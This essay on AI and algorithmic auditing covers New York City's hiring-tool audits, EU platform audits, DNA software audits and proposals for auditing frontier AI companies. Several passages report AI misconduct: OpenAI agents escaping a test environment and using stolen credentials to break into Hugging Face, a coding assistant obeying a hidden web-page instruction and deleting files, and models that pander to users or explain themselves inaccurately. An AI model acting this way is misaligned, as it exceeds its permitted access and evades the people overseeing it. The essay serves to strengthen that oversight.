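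Many of the reports contained basic mistakes or gaps. The central calculation divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, apparently because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

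The data behind the ratios were often a more serious problem. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the city permits when there are too few real records. The city sets no quality requirements for test data. In some of these audits, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In others, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Neither kind of audit could have detected bias in the tool.

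Even the real records were incomplete. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits most had not. The city does not allow auditors to estimate applicants' race or sex from other information, so auditors leave these applicants out.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the ratio. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 200 applicants, and its tool selects 50 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.45. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.45. A published ratio of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a true ratio anywhere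 between 0.45 and 1.45.

When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the proportion fell to 28%. Even then, a reader could not safely treat a ratio above 0.8 as evidence that the tool had met the four-fifths rule.

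Some companies nevertheless described the results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, in a report that omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards, including tools for which it lacked race or sex data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This wording will probably widen the expectations gap known from financial auditing.

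Results were also hard to compare over time. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Several employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy.

### When the state checked the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection might have caught many of these faults. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least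 17 potential violations.

The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. This breakdown comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that sells these audits. The 17 potential violations may not involve 17 different companies, and no court or tribunal has ruled on them. Still, such a large difference between two reviews of the same documents suggests that the department had barely checked them. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

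Timko and Schmidt report that the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had published, so the department reviewed only employers that had already posted an audit. For employers that hadn't, the city relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools during the review period, according to Hoodline (2026).

The city could easily have mistaken the low number of complaints for good compliance. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to make test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants are also badly placed to complain, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software caused the rejection, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score.

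In June 2025 the department's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its strategy as an "education-first approach".

It is less clear whether the department had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The wording supports the Comptroller's reading, since the enforcement clause lets the city's lawyers sue without requiring a complaint first. However, the law does not specify how the department should obtain records from an unwilling employer.

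### What New York has changed since

The department agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor yearly audit deadlines. It will also use interviews and tool demonstrations in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These changes would improve the department's review of existing audits more than its ability to find missing ones.

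Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration has since given the department more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in an autumn speech. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office with its own online complaint portal, Hoodline reports.

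More investigators could demand to know how an employer weights a tool's score, which would make it harder for employers to claim wrongly that a tool falls outside the definition. They could also reject an audit that used random scores without good reason. But setting a pass mark for the impact ratio, or requiring each employer to publish its own results separately, would need new rules or a new law.

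Other bodies are responsible for acting on a bad ratio. The department refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and federal law also prohibits hiring practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking this part of federal law, known as disparate impact. If it succeeds, job seekers will have fewer ways to use a published ratio to get a remedy.

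### The EU's audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers many kinds of online service, but it requires audits only of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of them must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with a long list of duties, from handling complaints to keeping a public archive of advertisements. The most ambitious duty is to identify, analyse and assess "systemic risks". *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on democratic processes, and other harms, such as those to public health. Recommendation algorithms can contribute to all four.

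Auditors under Local Law 144 mostly apply a formula, whereas European auditors of systemic risks must assess complex, constantly changing algorithms without a method prescribed by the Act. Suppose a video platform states that it limits how many videos about extreme dieting it recommends to teenagers. An auditor could read the policy, confirm that the right managers approved it and check a sample of engineering records. Or the auditor could create accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds, let them watch videos for several weeks and count what the platform recommended. If staff followed the policy but it did not work, it would pass the first check and fail the second.

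Under the Act, auditors must give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The Commission's detailed rules for these audits say that one negative conclusion about any of the Act's obligations makes the overall opinion on those obligations negative. The overall opinion is therefore not very informative, because a platform that falls short on its advertising archive can receive the same one as a platform that has ignored a danger to children. Readers have to look at the conclusion for each obligation to see the difference.

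A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion must respond in writing within one month, either adopting the auditor's recommendations or justifying its refusal and explaining what it will do instead. Platforms may remove confidential material from the published version, but the Commission receives the complete report. That gives the Commission a clear advantage over officials in New York City, who had to rely on other people's lists, and in Illinois, where the audited company redacts the copy it sends to the state. The Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for violating the Act.

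### Did traditional audit firms take over?

Terzis and colleagues examined this system, alongside the UK's Online Safety Act, before any reports existed. They studied the laws, companies' responses to public consultations, and the services audit firms were advertising. They warned that the "standardising grip of traditional auditors" could stifle ambitious methods from research on algorithms, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could also squeeze them out. In the dieting example, a firm used to checking financial controls would probably be more comfortable checking the approval records than testing with the imaginary teenagers. It could also apply the same checklist to every client.

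The prediction about who would do the work has come partly true, though specialists have had some of the market from the start. In the first round, the accountancy firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and X hired FTI Consulting, a business consultancy. Holistic AI, a specialist in AI, audited Wikipedia and had also produced a fifth of the Local Law 144 reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

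But an auditor's background does not settle the more important part of the warning, because a specialist can simply fill in a checklist, and a large accountancy firm can hire people who know how to test a recommendation algorithm. The relevant evidence is in the reports' sections on systemic risk. Terzis and colleagues were right if auditors mostly confirmed that a platform had written a risk assessment and followed its own procedure, but too gloomy if auditors ran their own tests and sometimes concluded that a platform had underestimated a risk. The 2024 paper gives good reasons to expect the first outcome, but as a forecast it cannot show what the auditors went on to do.

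It is also hard to credit the audits with the Commission's best-known case under the Act. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before X's first audit, and fined the company €120 million two years later over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. An audit could have supplied supporting evidence but did not start the case. The Act also gives the Commission other sources of information. Terzis and colleagues describe how approved researchers can request data from platforms to study systemic risks, while organisations known as trusted flaggers get priority when they report illegal content. These outsiders may find problems that an audit misses.

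### What this means for audits of general-purpose models

Neither law has produced evidence that compulsory audits reduce harm. Nobody systematically measured the bias of New York's hiring tools before July 2023, and there is no obvious comparison group of similar employers without an audit duty. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to observe. A law on general-purpose models would have the same problem unless regulators collected data before it took effect.

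New York's experience helps predict where such audits could go wrong. Some of the worst problems came from how the city wrote and enforced its law, and other legislators can avoid them. Illinois, for example, defines the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, which leaves a company much less room to decide that the law does not apply to it. Each company must also send its audit to the state, so officials should notice if one is missing.

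Pooling will be harder to avoid with general-purpose models, because thousands of businesses can build products on the same model, each with its own instructions, users and safeguards. A developer that reports how often its model gives harmful medical advice is averaging over all the situations in its test, much as a pooled audit averages over employers. The average rate could be low even if the model often gave harmful advice in one hospital's chatbot. Someone also has to decide which of the model's many uses to examine before counting anything, whereas a hiring tool has a clear outcome to count, because each applicant either advances or does not.

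The European audits are a closer precedent in this respect, since they also cover open-ended risks at very large companies. They show that legislators can make such companies commission yearly audits and respond to the findings in writing. But a positive opinion, like a clean report in Illinois, could still rest on a company's poor assessment of its own risks.

Auditors assessing the severe risks in the Illinois law also lack real records to work from. New York's auditors could usually use records of real applicants, and turned to test data when they had too few. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone kill more than 50 people must rely on artificial tests from the beginning. A well-designed test of a dangerous ability can be far more informative than a set of random scores. But New York left the quality of test data entirely to auditors, and some of them used data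 that could not have revealed a problem.

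## Should an audit examine the model, the product or the company?

New York's auditors examine one hiring tool at a time, while Illinois will have auditors check whether a whole company has kept its promises. Many evaluators of general-purpose AI test only a model. All of them could assess the same technology carefully and still reach different conclusions, because they would be examining different things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that badly designed rules for outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm.

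### One model, three findings

Suppose a company trains a model to write and repair software. An auditor tests the model without input or output filters and finds that it writes working attack code in 30 of 100 attempts. Someone testing only the finished product might miss this, because the product's filter would block the requests. The ability still matters, since a criminal could get around the filter or steal the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions without safeguards to find out how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed.

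The company then turns the model into a coding assistant that can browse the web and edit customers' files. The auditor hides an instruction in a web page about a common bug. When the assistant reads the page, it follows the instruction and deletes a folder. Testing the model on its own could not have revealed this fault, because it had no web access and no files to delete.

The company's own engineers used the model for two months before its release. They turned off the filter because it got in their way, gave the model passwords to internal servers and let it run overnight with nobody checking what it did. An auditor could test both the model and the product thoroughly without learning about any of this.

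In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and the scope was also narrow. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to the opening of METR's report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. Earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process were out of scope. In a letter to OpenAI that September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts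 that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. He also cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit. Even if METR's account of that one week is entirely right, a regulator could not learn from it how far the problem extended.

### Three audits that depend on one another

In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines whether the developer's management structure is adequate, who is responsible for what, and whether the developer keeps a usable record of how it built the model. A model audit, done after initial training but before release, covers the model's performance, robustness, security and truthfulness. An application audit examines whether the purpose and functions of a product built on the model are lawful,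 and how the product affects users over time.

The auditors pass their results to one another. For example, a governance auditor might discover that the developer cannot say where some of its training data came from. The model auditor would then have reason to check whether the model repeats people's private details. If it does, the auditor of a hospital chatbot built on that model needs to know before the hospital connects the chatbot to patient records.

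Using three audits is more realistic than expecting one test to cover everything, but the companies involved have to share information. The developer commissions the governance and model audits, and the hospital commissions the application audit. If the developer keeps its reports confidential, the hospital's auditor has to start again with much less access. The audits could also miss a tool that only the developer's staff use, unless somebody treats it as an application.

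### A record of who decided what

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff can carry out while they build a system. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

To audit the coding assistant, the internal auditors would first review its intended use and ask whom it might harm. They would then map the people involved, interview them and start a list of possible failures, such as deleting a customer's files. Next they would use a checklist to collect documents about the data, the model and its development, and would record any missing document as a finding. They would then test for the failures on their list. Finally, they would compare the results with the company's stated principles and write a plan for reducing the risks.

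The process also produces a design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices. It gathers documents showing how the system developed and why. Suppose the assistant deletes a customer's files a year after launch. The design history file might show that a tester reported the fault in March, a product manager judged it too rare to delay the launch, and a vice-president agreed. Without this record, an investigator would have to rely on what those people remembered and were willing to say.

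A manager who expects a lawsuit may avoid writing down doubts. But an outside auditor can later check the file against test logs and emails, which is much easier than reconstructing the decision without any records.

### The case for auditing the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. The first is intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development. The second is unintended behaviour, which includes both simple errors and models pursuing goals that nobody gave them. The third is information security, which covers stolen models and leaked user data. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm. According to the paper, the California and New York laws on frontier developers leave out this last category completely.

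They compared the categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those causing little damage, such as made-up citations in a book. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. An auditor would struggle to trace such changes to one company's decisions.

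Their main argument concerns what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company. A developer runs many models at once, so the auditor may examine the well-behaved flagship and miss a version with weaker safeguards made for one customer. Staff may change a product's tools or filters after the audit without changing the underlying model. Components that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may supply the pieces across several. Or the company may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so a thief could copy it and run it without any safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have had research stolen.

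To avoid these errors, auditors would examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware usage records can reveal activity that nobody mentioned. If a company's computers were in use for 100,000 hours in a quarter and its staff can account for only 70,000, the auditor should ask about the other 30,000, which could reflect bad bookkeeping or a hidden training run.

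The argument does not make bad audit results weaker evidence, since a single badly protected model can be enough to show that a company is unsafe. A narrow audit is also enough to support an equally narrow claim.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, because the levels don't measure safety.

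| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor checks | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, in several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says, including that its practice matches its documents | Feasible now |
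| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A sample of the company's own tests, which the auditor repeats; whether the audited model is the one in use; decision records; interviews across departments | That the areas not sampled resemble those sampled, and that the company is not deceiving the auditor | Forecast for early to mid-2026; pilots now include parts of it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | "Very difficult" in January 2026; possible in early 2027 with enough investment |
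| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied encryption | Infeasible in January 2026; possible in late 2027 with enough investment |

The cost figures are rough guesses. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

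An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily have missed an ability that takes skilful prompting to bring out. An AAL-2 auditor has a good chance of catching a company that reported only its best test results, but would probably not uncover a planned fraud. These are the only two levels within reach, and both assume the company is basically honest. A regulator who suspects a company of hiding something needs at least AAL-3.

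Some newer work goes beyond AAL-1 in places. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its work from inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months there looking for models that try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use. This gives them a broad view of the company but covers only one danger. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It should be able to say how well those tests detect deception, but not necessarily whether managers act on the results.

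### A compliant audit that left out the analyst

In forensic laboratories, for example, an auditor can meet a standard but miss the main question. Many American laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially when it comes from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did instead. An analyst must first estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can badly distort the ratio.

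Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these internal audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five audit reports on a program called STRmix with the standard and concluded that all five could count as compliant.

Yet two of the laboratories measured the software's error rates after telling it the true number of contributors, which an analyst would not know in a real case. When a New York City laboratory used its analysts' own estimates, they were too low in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software detects a true contributor 95% of the time when it has the correct number and 70% of the time when the number is too low. An audit of the software alone would report 95%, but a jury would want to know the rate for analyst and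 software together. If the analysts got the other 15 mixtures right, that rate would be 0.375 × 95% + 0.625 × 70%, or about 79%.

The standard is also meant to help laboratories decide which kinds of sample the software can handle reliably, but none of the five used the failures it observed to limit which samples the software should be used on. In Maryland's tests, the software missed true contributors up to 16% of the time in some conditions, yet the report concluded that it had performed "as expected". The New York report stated that a trained analyst would notice certain wrong results, but did not test this.

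Jin and colleagues blame the wording of ASB 018, which defines the system as software, with or without hardware, and so leaves out the analyst. The standard directs laboratories to "address" accuracy and, separately, to evaluate what users type in, so a laboratory can do both without finding out how users' mistakes affect accuracy. This matters in court because judges have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, and one federal court treated compliance with the standard as a point in favour of admitting the evidence.

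The researchers read the standard as permissively as they could, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only one includes a claim of compliance. The study therefore shows what ASB 018 allows, but provides little evidence of how often laboratories use that leeway.

### Who answers for the company's decisions?

An auditor who examines the company can find out who had the power to stop a release. Naming an executive is a common remedy for vague responsibility. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies to certify their financial reports personally. AI companies could similarly have a named executive sign each decision to release a model. But if a head of safety signs without the power to delay a launch, the signature mainly gives the company someone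 to blame. To check whether the executive has that power, an auditor can look at several past launches and find out whether the executive saw the test results before the decision and ever insisted on a change.

Auditors can examine a board in much the same way. Blumenthal asked OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, learned of the agents' break-ins and what part it played in overseeing the investigation. He also asked whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. These are good questions for an auditor too, because dated minutes and emails can help answer them. If managers told the committee about a serious incident only after the public knew, the committee's approval of the company's safety policy would count for much less.

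It can also be unclear whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for testing. Suppose a developer shows that its model answers general medical questions well. A hospital connects the model to its patient records, and the chatbot confuses two patients with the same surname. The developer never tested the model with those records, and the hospital assumed the developer's testing was enough. Brundage and colleagues leave companies that only deploy other firms' models out of their proposal. They accept that someone must also assess high-risk uses, and argue that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. These audits would not have helped the hospital unless a contract or law also specified who had to test the model with the hospital's records.

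The DNA laboratories had the same difficulty. ASB 018 often does not specify who must carry out a test. In the Colorado report, the laboratory's quality director wrote that ESR, the software's developer, had submitted the audit summary and its data files. Any analysts in those tests may have worked for ESR and had different training from the people who would handle real cases.

Employees often know about undocumented problems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff about how the company really makes decisions, which may reveal a habit of cutting corners. For the highest levels of assurance, they also want protected channels for whistleblowers, and even rewards. Without that protection, employees take a personal risk by being frank with an auditor.

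### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

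The three give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. She says that she had permission to use it for recruiting and had asked for the access to end, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting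 safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three also deny leaking information to the press.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an auditor. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since some details of its systems would help attackers. But employees who think they could be fired for being frank with an auditor will probably say less, even if they are mistaken about why their colleagues left. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would protect employees and make it easier for a company to show that a dismissal was fair. A regulator could go further and require an independent review whenever a company dismisses an auditor's main contact.

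The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. METR is still working with OpenAI as part of the November programme, whose rules include sections on discussions with employees and on resolving disputes. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers told NPR the programme falls far short of it.

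### Do company-wide audits turn into reviews of paperwork?

There is a real danger that company audits will check paperwork rather than practice, as there is with the EU's platform audits, because a company that expects an audit can write excellent policies. Brundage and colleagues themselves note that financial auditors have struggled with a focus on procedure that can lead them to miss deeper problems.

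A wide scope also leaves auditors less time for each part of the audit. Apollo's six people spent four months, or 24 person-months, on one danger. If a team of that size covered all four of the proposed risk categories in the same time, and examined systems, hardware and governance for each, it would have two person-months for each combination. With so little time, many auditors would read the documents and skip the tests.

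Yet the DNA laboratories ran many tests and still missed the main question, so testing doesn't always prevent box-ticking. Auditors do better when they check documents and test results against each other. Suppose a company's policy is never to release a model before outside testers have finished. The auditor could choose one release, compare its approval date with the dates in the test logs, repeat a few of the tests on the released model, and separately interview the lead tester and the manager who approved it. If the manager approved the release on 9 June and the testers finished on 12 June, the company broke its own rule, even if the policy looks good and the model performs well.

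This takes much longer than reading a policy, so an auditor can do it for only a few decisions. The auditor should choose which ones, because the company would choose releases that went well.

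## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor can compare approval dates with test logs only if the company provides both, and companies often resist. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a conflict in which auditors ask to see more of a model and companies refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Finding out whether a chatbot treats two groups of users alike requires different access from finding out whether it lies, or whether a manager ignored a warning about it.

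### What each kind of access allows

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in broken English. With black-box access, the auditor can describe the same symptoms in fluent and in broken English, several hundred times each, and compare the replies. This may well reveal a difference, but it won't explain why the difference exists, and it reveals little about symptoms the auditor didn't try.

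Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, giving each possible next piece a probability. If the chatbot told every patient in the test to see a doctor today, all the replies would look equally good, but the probabilities might show that it was almost as likely to say "next week" to the patients with broken English. Reading the model's raw reasoning, as METR did in its pilot with four developers, probably counts as grey-box access too, since it is more than an ordinary user gets.

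An auditor with white-box access can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input). The auditor can also train the model further to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

Organisational access covers the company rather than the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls a similar category "outside-the-box" access, which includes code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. With this access, the auditor might learn that everyone who rated the chatbot's practice answers was a native English speaker. This fact would suggest a cause and a remedy, and the auditor could not have learned it even from a complete copy of the model.

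| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Whether the system failed on the inputs tried | How it behaves on other inputs, and why it failed |
| Grey-box | Also read some internal information, such as probabilities | How close the model came to giving a different answer | Most of the causes |
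| White-box | Also inspect weights and activations, and train the model further | Whether a dangerous ability remains beneath the safeguards | What staff knew and decided |
| Organisational | Read documents, logs and training data, and interview staff | Why the company built and released the system as it did | How the system behaves in situations that nobody recorded |

Access to company records, in the last row, is separate from the other kinds of access. An auditor can have extensive records without being able to send the model any prompts.

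### The case against relying on outputs

As far as the public knew when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the most advanced models had only black-box access and a few documents. The paper argues that this is too little for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

If an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harmful replies, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tries is about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A service that handles a million conversations a day could still give about 3,000 harmful replies a day. The estimate also assumes that the auditor's conversations resemble those of real users, some of whom will try hard to break the safeguards.

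White-box access makes the search more efficient. The auditor can calculate a gradient, which measures how much each small change inside the model would push it towards a chosen result. The auditor can then follow the gradient towards a failure instead of guessing. These searches find inputs that look like gibberish and that human testers would be very unlikely to think of. The auditor can also disturb the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves safely, that is better evidence of safety than a list of prompts could provide.

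Perhaps the strongest argument for white-box access is that it lets auditors train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A black-box auditor might therefore record hundreds of refusals from a model that still has dangerous abilities. This matters most if someone could steal the weights, or if the developer publishes them or lets customers train the model.

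Inspecting a model's internals can also help rule out a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor worried that a chatbot adapts its answers to users' politics could compare its replies to conservatives and liberals, but could never test every question. With white-box access, the auditor could also check whether the model's activations differ according to the user's stated politics. If no classifier could use the activations to tell the two groups apart, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot does not pander to users' politics.

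Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute, because language models often give inaccurate explanations of how they reached a decision. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the auditor's test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Some of these advantages are smaller for chatbots than for other kinds of AI. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. They also acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand have found some of the most effective attacks on language models, and that methods for interpreting activations are imperfect. Attacks that researchers developed on a freely available model also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret. A black-box auditor can likewise use attacks developed on other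 models.

Goyal and colleagues mention an experiment that compared the two approaches more directly. Teams of auditors competed to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. The result supports Casper and colleagues, though it doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data.

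### The case for black-box access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it produces concrete evidence about the system being audited. With this access, an auditor can use the same method regardless of the model's internals, repeat queries as often as necessary, and pose less risk to the developer's secrets. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

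This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. An auditor who only read the developer's documents would be worse off in some ways than one who only tested the system. Illinois's law may permit an audit based only on documents.

Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. It is more reasonable if it refers only to code, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and the program that runs them may be quite ordinary. But that would be no reason to withhold the weights, the training data or the company's test results from auditors.

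### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors access. Someone who copies a model's weights has the most valuable part of the product. Training records can reveal methods that competitors want, and logs can contain users' private conversations. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used ordinary queries to work out features of a secret model, extract text from its training data, or train an imitation.

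Auditors can also be careless. In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach an AI model, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. A fault in METR's public transcript viewer had also exposed unpublished test data. Ottenheimer (2026), a fierce critic of METR's work at OpenAI, recounts both lapses in *METR DFIR Role*. Neither exposed a model's weights, but a developer could reasonably ask how well an auditor protects its systems before giving it anything more sensitive.

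Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections. Under the technical approach, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor sends a program, and the developer's computers run it on the model and return the results. The auditor can develop the program on a mock model with invented data before it is run on the real ones. This could protect privacy as well as trade secrets, because the auditor could measure how the system treats users without reading their conversations.

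Designing such an interface is difficult. Sharing a small part of the weights may be harmless, while some measurements that seem less revealing could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a request and someone else decides whether to allow it. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model and returned the real results.

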